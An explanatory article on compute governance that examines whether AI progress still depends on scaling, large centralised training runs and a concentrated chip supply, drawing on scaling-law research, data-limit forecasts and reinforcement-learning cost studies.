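# How long AI progress will depend on scaling, large training runs and concentrated chip supply

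## The three dependences and why compute controls rest on them

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on, rather than through what AI systems do. A government might require companies to report their largest projects, block exports of advanced chips or, in the more drastic proposals, ban projects above a certain size. Such rules depend on three features of how companies currently build AI: the best systems have used more and more computing power, companies have trained them in a small number of very large facilities, and only a few firms can make the chips. Any of these could change, and researchers disagree sharply about how soon.

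### Basic terms

"Compute" can mean hardware (chips and the equipment around them) or an amount of calculation. The amount is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the compute that goes into a model to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed.

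The models at issue are neural networks, each made up of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights. It starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data, much of it text from the internet. Post-training then makes the model useful, through methods such as practice on selected examples and rewards for good answers. A training cluster is a group of chips that work as one system on a single training run. Inference is running the finished model. One chatbot answer takes very little compute compared with training, but a popular model answers hundreds of millions of people, and its inference can use many times more compute over its life than its training did.

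Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years, to do that work. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need about 116 days if none sat idle.

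Figures like this are rough. Developers seldom publish them, so outsiders estimate them from remarks about cost and comparisons with other models. Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it labels the number speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. There is also no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. The term usually covers only the final run, which leaves out earlier experiments and often post-training. The European Union's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. When a law attaches duties to a compute threshold, the counting method can determine whether a model falls under it.

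### The case for governing AI through compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute controls. Nineteen researchers, several of them at OpenAI, wrote the paper. It argues that compute matters to AI progress. The amount used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months since 2010, while the number of operations a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by buying far more chips, and they kept buying because the models kept improving. The paper also argues that governments can control compute more easily than any other input to AI, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms supply it.

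Large training runs can be detected because they need such large facilities. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) took tens of thousands of chips in a building as large as several football fields. They estimate that a 20,000-chip machine of a kind Amazon had just announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of now has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, which makes it even harder to hide. But a satellite picture of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing, and most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI. A regulator needs the owner's cooperation to find out what the chips are being used for.

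Chips are excludable because they are physical objects. Whoever holds one can refuse to sell it or rent it out, or can unplug it, and only one customer can use it at a time. But anyone can copy an algorithm once it is published, as the US government found when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

An inspector can measure compute by counting chips and looking up how fast each one runs. Nobody knows how to measure the combined abilities of a research team in this way, and in a free country there are good reasons not to let a regulator try.

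AI progress also depends on a concentrated chip supply chain. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relied on EUV lithography machines, which print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light and which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The American company Nvidia held more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. The concentration in manufacturing has not changed much since. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) finds that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

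Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate data, algorithms and talent high on none of them. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, though the reverse ranking seems hard to defend. Even if the ranking is right, it doesn't follow that governments should control compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper by Heim, Anderljung and some of its other authors, warns that the same powers could help to entrench authoritarian regimes.

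The step from governing chips to governing AI is a weaker point in the argument, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. They write that compute governance works better when a given level of capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when a large training run has to happen in a large data centre. They think long-run trends are slowly weakening all three conditions.

### Three dependences, and how they come apart

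It helps to separate what the argument takes for granted.

AI progress has a *dependence on scale* as long as better models come from more compute. Without this dependence, a regulator who counts FLOP learns little about what a model can do, even though FLOP are easy to count.

AI progress has a *dependence on centralised training* as long as developers have to train frontier models in a few large clusters. Developers keep a cluster's chips in one place because chips training the same model constantly exchange data, and distance makes this slow and expensive, though a cluster could in principle be spread across sites. Most of the detectability that Sastry and colleagues describe comes from this concentration of chips.

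AI progress *depends on concentrated chip supply* as long as a few firms make the advanced chips and the equipment used to produce them. A state that wants to keep chips from a buyer needs the cooperation of those firms and the countries they operate in. If the buyer could turn to twenty other suppliers, a refusal by one would achieve little.

Each of the three dependences can fail on its own, though people often discuss them as a single fact about AI. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a mild example for scale. It very probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods and predicts that OpenAI will return to larger runs once it learns to scale those methods up. The other two dependences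 held. OpenAI did not spread its training over small sites, and it did not need fewer chips. Epoch estimates, from press projections, that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Centralised training could end while the other two dependences hold. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development, describes how a developer could split one training run among many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. The run would still take an enormous amount of compute, and the chips would still come from the same few factories. A legal limit on the size of training runs would make as much sense as before, but inspectors would find it far harder to detect the runs that break it.

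Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows that there is a second source of AI chips, though not yet one comparable to Nvidia. It uses Ascend chips, which the Chinese company designs itself. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Publications* estimates the data centre's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the SpaceX facility in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. Huawei is still gathering a great many chips in one place, presumably because scale is still useful.

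Of the three dependences, the one on scale is the most important for compute controls. If training became possible on widely scattered chips, governments could still try to limit who gets chips. If chip supply spread to many countries, they could still look for large clusters. But if scale stopped mattering altogether, neither approach would work. In Barnett's limiting case, somebody could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and it would not matter how few firms make the most advanced chips.

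### Frontier capability and fixed capability

The claim that AI needs a lot of compute is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement over compute controls comes from that ambiguity. It might mean that advancing the frontier takes ever more compute, so that a developer must use more than anyone has used before to build a better model than any that exists today. Or it might mean that a fixed capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, takes a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues more or less accept the first claim and reject the second. They expect the compute behind the best model at any given time to keep rising, and the compute needed to match any particular earlier model, such as GPT-4, to keep falling as methods improve.

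Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run so far. Some years later, the largest runs use 10²⁸ FLOP, and better methods can produce the same capability with 10²⁴. A regulator who still monitors only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP will see each new frontier model but miss developers who reproduce the original capability that way.

Whether that is a failure depends on the regulator's aim. If the aim is to keep a country's companies ahead of a rival's, relative capability is what matters. The best models will stay with a small number of well-supplied developers "as long as scaling continues to pay dividends", as Heim and colleagues put it. If the aim is that nobody should have the capability, control over large runs can only delay its spread. The delay may still be useful. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that frontier developers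 encounter a new capability first, and that others can use the interval to study it and prepare defences before it spreads.

Some capabilities never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, outperformed humans at the task after fewer than 10²³ training operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 accounted for such cases by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, compared with 10²⁶ for AI models in general.

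By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading openly published models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. So a capability may be very expensive to create and still spread cheaply once a developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them. This is the main reason proposals for compute controls focus on training. By the time a dangerous model exists, training has finished on the large cluster that a regulator could have found.

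### The kinds of control

Five kinds of measure come up repeatedly in these debates:

- Reporting thresholds: developers must notify a government of any training run above a set number of FLOP.
- Training caps: states forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP.
- Chip export controls: a state bars sales of advanced AI chips to certain countries, as the United States did to China in October 2022.
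- Equipment export controls: a state bars sales of the machines and software that such chips are made with.
- Chip tracking: a registry, or a mechanism on the chip itself, records where AI chips are and who holds them.

Compute controls rely on the three dependences to different degrees. Reporting thresholds and training caps are set in numbers of operations, so they make sense only if scale matters, and a cap also requires clusters big enough for inspectors to find. Both kinds of export control need a concentrated chip supply. Chip tracking is easiest when a few factories make the new chips and the chips go into a few large data centres.

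Compute thresholds have a short and mixed record in law. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which set a general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, on taking office in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. The threshold in the EU's AI Act survived. The first model in Epoch AI's data with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, so as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, no model crossed the American order's general threshold while the order was in force. Epoch extrapolated from the trend to expect about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

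## Whether more pre-training compute still yields better models

A rule that counts FLOP is worth having only if extra FLOP still produce better models. The main evidence that they do comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs and use to predict the results of larger ones. These laws describe only pre-training.

### How scaling laws work

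A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which is its average error in guessing the next token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every token in a text it has never seen, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

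Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. (Parameters are, near enough, the network's weights.) They found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or compute, and some of these curves held over more than seven orders of magnitude. For a developer who divides compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data, their law is roughly

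L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about five and a half times bigger and using only about 1.8 times as much data. Over the next two years, developers built very large models without increasing the data to match. DeepMind, for instance, trained its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher on 300 billion tokens.

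Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this was a poor use of compute. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that treats the size of the model and the amount of data separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. "My sister's name is" has many reasonable continuations.
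- A and α determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how quickly that loss shrinks as the model grows.
- B and β do the same for the limited amount of data.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Total training compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model only by using less data.

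Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow about equally fast as compute increases. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task they tried. So even the research that built the case for scaling showed that compute alone doesn't determine capability. The scaling formula gives the improvement from more compute for one set of methods, and better methods change how large that improvement is.

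### A tenfold rise in compute

The coefficients Hoffmann and colleagues published with this formula turned out to be unreliable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the published coefficients fitted them badly. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that small would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The new estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

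With these coefficients, the best use of a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, a little more than Chinchilla's, is to train a model of about 96 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. The parameter term, A/N^α, is then 0.073, and the data term, B/D^β, is 0.069. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.96.

Now raise the budget to 10²⁵ FLOP. The best plan multiplies the parameters by about 3.3 and the data by about 3.1, which together use up the tenfold increase. The parameter term falls to 0.048 and the data term to 0.046, and the loss is now about 1.91. (Had the developer put all the new compute into a larger model and kept the old data, the loss would have been slightly worse, at 1.92.) Further tenfold increases go the same way:

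| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.960 | – |
| 10²⁵ | 310 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.880 | 0.032 |
| 10²⁷ | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion | 1.859 | 0.021 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that remains above E, so each step reduces loss by less than the one before and takes ten times as much compute. The lower rows also extrapolate well beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, whose largest models had about 16 billion parameters. A developer in 2026, with other data and a different model design, would have different coefficients but a curve of the same shape.

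How good the returns look depends on what is counted as error. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and compute, points out that AI companies have had to use a million times as much compute to cut a model's errors in half. This follows from Kaplan's exponent, since 2 to the power of 1/0.05 is about a million. But Kaplan's simple law has no floor, so it counts the unpredictability of text as error that a better model might remove. Under the re-estimated formula, halving the part of the loss above E still takes about 49 times the compute.

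### Why small gains in loss may be large gains in use

Nobody pays for a lower loss. People pay for working software or a correct diagnosis, and no formula converts one into the other.

There is a decent reason to think the conversion favours further scaling. If a single mistake ruins a 1,000-step task, a model that errs on one step in 1,000 will finish the task about 37% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to about 61%. Each halving also doubles the length of the task that the model can complete with a given chance of success. A small improvement per step could therefore make the difference in whether people can give the model a day's work.

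*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) makes this argument and tests it on a simple task that gives models the plan and the knowledge they need, leaving them only to carry out many steps in a row. Larger models completed more steps correctly, even where small models were perfect on a single step. The arithmetic above assumes that the steps are independent, but in this test a model that had already made mistakes became more likely to make new ones, and using a larger model did not fix this.

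The argument also doesn't show that lower loss means lower error rates, since average loss might fall because the model guesses punctuation better. For some uses, the extra accuracy has no value because the old model was already good enough. Although diminishing returns in loss are well established, constant or rising returns in usefulness are plausible for long tasks but unproven in general.

### What OpenAI's figures add

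Until recently, outsiders had little way of checking whether the pattern still held at the frontier, because developers keep their losses secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its main models since GPT-3.5 to support a proposal for shared limits on development. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says OpenAI scored each base model (the model after pre-training) on a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code, held out from training.

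GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models score below 0.8. A score of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and a score of 0.91 means 40%. A model that OpenAI credits with striking results in mathematics scored 0.76, which means 47%. These scores can't be compared with the losses in the worked example, which were measured on a different kind of text.

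Log-perplexity fell very unevenly. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models OpenAI had reported, leaving out an unreleased internal one. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

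GPT-4.5 is the best evidence that scaling did not stop working during the flat stretch. OpenAI built it as a much larger model, and it scored better than the models released around it and about as well as GPT-5.5, which came out only in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that GPT-5 then used less training compute than GPT-4.5. So for much of this period OpenAI was not scaling up pre-training from one model to the next, and when it did, the loss fell. A flat line can also hide progress, because a developer that matches an old loss with a smaller model has a cheaper product. The flat stretch does show that models can become far more useful while their pre-training loss barely moves, since OpenAI's reasoning models arrived in those same years.

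The steep fall in 2026 is harder to interpret. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to AI automating the work. The published figures don't show how much came from research and how much from compute, because they are plotted against dates. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training FLOP. Ten times the compute with unchanged methods could give the same score as unchanged compute with methods ten times as efficient, but the two cases have very different implications for governing AI through compute.

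Some evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (short for recursive self-improvement) reports that METR found the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out extra compute as the source of the speed-up and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning from the public version. The finding also covers only the speed-up, so compute could still be supplying much of the progress Anthropic was making before then.

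Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI tested its models on code and developers have been putting more emphasis on code in training. A model trained on more code will predict code better, whether or not it has improved at anything else. OpenAI concedes a version of this for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training data makes their ability to predict code a poor guide to their general ability.

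Ivanov gives a partial reply in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He took 19 reasoning models with published weights and measured how well their base models predicted code, web text and a mixture of other material. Models with the same base-model perplexity still improved on a broad index of benchmarks, at about 52% of the pace of the best open models. The three sets of perplexity scores correlated strongly, and this result hardly depended on which he used. So roughly half of the progress, at least among open models, doesn't show up in perplexity. His check on code may not carry over to OpenAI, whose training data outsiders can't inspect.

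How a developer divides text into tokens could also distort the results. After GPT-4, OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary with longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, later models will look worse than they are. That could account for some of the flat stretch, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

Microsoft has since reported a comparable score for its MAI-2 Base model, which uses the same tokens as OpenAI's models. It scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that the low scores reflect some peculiarity of OpenAI's training, but it does not answer Ord, because Microsoft used the same code. Such comparisons are also rare. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief says that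 different companies' scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score does not prove accuracy.

On balance, the figures are good evidence that pre-training still has room to improve, and weaker evidence that compute is what improved it.

### Hooker's case against scaling

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab before co-founding her own company, thinks the field has put too much faith in size. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones from a year or two before. Researchers can delete many of a trained network's weights with little harm, which suggests that much of its size was wasted. Better data can substitute for compute. Scaling laws also predict loss rather than the capabilities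 people want to know about.

One of her comparisons is between Falcon 180B, from 2023, and Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed it the following year with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But parameter count is a poor measure of compute. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama on about 15 trillion. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the small Llama about 7 × 10²³. The newer model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, which is a large reduction for a single year but far smaller than the difference in parameters suggests.

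More importantly, Llama 3 8B was smaller than Falcon, but Meta also built it with newer methods and better data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Its success shows that the methods improved. Testing whether scale still helps requires keeping the methods the same and changing the size, and Meta did almost exactly that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives results for three models from one family, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they scored 69.4%, 83.6% and 87.3%. The largest took around 50 times the compute of the smallest. Scores rose with each increase in size, though the second gain was much smaller than the first, partly because there was less room left at the top of the test.

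Getting more out of each unit of pre-training compute doesn't mean that adding compute no longer improves models, just as cars that travel further on a litre of petrol than they did in 1975 still go further on two litres than on one.

The point about deleted weights has a similar weakness. Researchers usually have to train the large network before they can prune it, so the developer has already used the compute. The point does suggest that current training is wasteful and that somebody may find a way to train with less compute.

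Hooker's claim about prediction is better supported. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed earlier results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple scaling trend in only 39% of cases. In others, it jumped or got worse as models grew. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in scaling, says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity. It expects new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but says it does not know what they will be.

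Hooker gives good reasons to distrust any fixed conversion from FLOP to capability, and regulators should take them seriously. The stronger claim, that more compute has stopped producing better models, would require evidence that a developer scaled up a current method severalfold and saw no improvement. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, but it isn't such a case, because its loss fell.

### The limited stock of human text

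Even if scaling works, developers could run out of training data. In the worked example, the best use of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 50 trillion tokens, and each tenfold increase in compute roughly triples the number of tokens needed.

The usual reference is *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. It estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for differences in quality and for repeated use of the same text. If trends continued, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. By the formula above, a run that makes the best use of its compute would need 300 trillion tokens at about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 80 times Grok 4's estimated training compute. Many developers would reach the limit sooner, because they train smaller models on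 extra data so that the models are cheaper to run.

Forecasts of this kind have been too early before. A 2022 version of the same study predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The researchers moved the date later after others found that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as books and other selected sources, and that repetition does less harm than they had assumed. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as having new text. Further repetition helps less and eventually not at all.

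If training data ran out, more compute would still improve models, but by less and less. In Hoffmann's formula, when the amount of data D is fixed, the data term stops shrinking but the parameter term can still fall.

Developers' main answer is synthetic data, text that a model writes to train other models. Training on it can make models collapse, but mainly when synthetic text replaces human text. In the best-known warning, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of models on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and the text eventually degenerated. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added the synthetic data to it, and the collapse did not occur.

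Developers already use synthetic data on a large scale. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters whose training mix was 40% synthetic. It beat GPT-4o, which had written much of that synthetic data, on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot tested rewording text instead of repeating it. A model trained ten times on the same text answered about 24% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with about 29% when it was trained once on each of ten rewordings.

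These results are encouraging, but they don't show that synthetic text could replace hundreds of trillions of tokens of human writing. Rewording adds no new facts, and invented exercises are most reliable in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Producing synthetic data also takes compute, since a model has to write every token and often writes several versions for each one the developer keeps. If synthetic data does work at scale, developers will need more chips to make up for a shortage of human text.

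## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on running models

Developers also use compute to improve results after pre-training. Since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024, they have put much more compute into reinforcement learning and into letting the finished model write at length before answering.

### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. It is easiest to apply where a computer can check the result, as with a maths problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass tests.

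*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical arrangement. One group of chips runs the current model, which makes 16 attempts at each of 48 maths problems. A checker scores every attempt, for instance with 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A second group of chips then adjusts the model's weights to make its better attempts more likely and its worse ones less likely. The first group receives the new weights, and the cycle starts again.

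"Better" here means better than the model's own average on that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. The update then pushes the model towards each success with a strength of 0.75 and away from each failure with a strength of 0.25. If all 16 succeed, or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

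Producing the attempts takes a lot of inference. In this arrangement, an attempt could be about 14,000 tokens long, so a single update could require generating 11 million tokens. The model has to finish each token before it can start the next, which leaves much of a chip's computing power idle. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and considerably less in reinforcement learning.

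Reinforcement learning also gives the model little information for the compute it uses. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts, while in reinforcement learning it may get only a single score for thousands of tokens of reasoning. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. But it lets the model discover methods that no human text contains, because the checker rewards any method that works.

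### Why longer answers are better answers

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so it can do very little calculation for a hard question if it has to answer at once. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens in total, and can use each step in the next, check its work or start again.

More inference compute can improve a model's performance substantially. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, o1's score rose from about 20% to about 80% as OpenAI gave it 100 times as much inference compute. But a developer has to pay for long answers every time somebody asks a question, whereas it pays for training only once, however many people use the model.

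### Ord's estimate of the returns

Ord compares the gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, a preprint based on charts OpenAI published with its reasoning models. The o1 charts plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is roughly half as steep, so Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

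Taken literally, those four percentages imply a factor closer to 4,000. Ord's rounder number better fits a later chart that includes OpenAI's o3 model, where the score on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

Ord also distinguishes between two effects of reinforcement learning, which makes a model somewhat better at answers of a given length and lets it make good use of much longer ones. In an early example he examined, the model improved a little at the same length and much more once it could use about 30 times as many tokens. If that is typical, much of the apparent gain from training comes from longer answers, which users have to pay for each time.

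Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning with little effect on total training compute, because they started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. The same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord reads a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 as evidence that xAI already used equal amounts for the two, though the chart had no numbers.

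He also estimates that a gain comparable to one step in the GPT series, which used to take 100 times as much pre-training compute, would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. That estimate comes from multiplying several rough conversions together, so it is much less reliable than the simple arithmetic about costs.

### The shape of the reinforcement-learning curve

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's data are too sparse to support a figure like 10,000. OpenAI left the compute figures off its charts, and the slopes are based on a few data points. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of its costs, so the returns may have improved since then.

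The study by Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, is much better evidence on how these curves behave, though at a smaller scale. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), mainly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They held back 1,000 problems from training and measured every 100 updates how often the model solved them. Its success rate followed an S-shaped curve when they plotted it against the logarithm of compute:

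R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the success rate after C units of reinforcement-learning compute.
- R₀ is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B determines how steeply the curve rises.

In one of the paper's runs, B was about 2. At that value, the model has 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. Another tenfold increase would add only about 1 percentage point. Pre-training also approaches a limit, but far more slowly. In the previous section's worked example, each tenfold increase in compute removed only about a third of the remaining reducible loss.

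The ceiling, however, depends on the model, method and set of problems. In one test, using higher numerical precision in the network's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling, and so did larger batches of problems. Some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones. Khatri and colleagues combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL, which outperformed four recipes published by other developers. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used.

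The curves also predicted later results well. In the largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the results from the second. Developers may therefore become able to plan for reinforcement learning, as they already do for pre-training.

Using a bigger model made an especially large difference. A much larger Meta model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, ranks model size as the most powerful of the four ways of scaling up that Khatri and colleagues tested. But the one-sixth figure excludes the compute Meta had already used to pre-train the larger model. Reinforcement learning can substitute for some pre-training, but it also yields larger gains when applied to a strong pre-trained model, so developers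 still have a reason to build one.

How far these results apply to frontier models is uncertain. Even at full speed, the chips in the 100,000-hour run could have done only about 10²⁴ operations, roughly a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, and the model went through the same training set many times. A developer that kept adding new problems might not reach a ceiling so soon. The study supports Ord's view that returns diminish for a fixed model and method. It also supports Epoch's view that the slope of one company's early charts is weak evidence of what a better method could do.

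### Whether longer answers stay expensive

Epoch AI accepts that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer answers. Its second objection is that the cost of those answers falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell to about a third.

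Epoch estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate large ones, since these models tend to fail more easily in other uses.

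*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, questions whether the rising cost of running models shows worsening returns. Models now do longer jobs, and longer jobs cost more, just as a contractor charges more for ten hours of work than for one without being any less efficient. The better test is whether a model's cost is rising as a share of what a person would charge for the same work. Redwood estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a human on tasks long enough that the models succeed only half the time, and that this share has not grown as models have improved.

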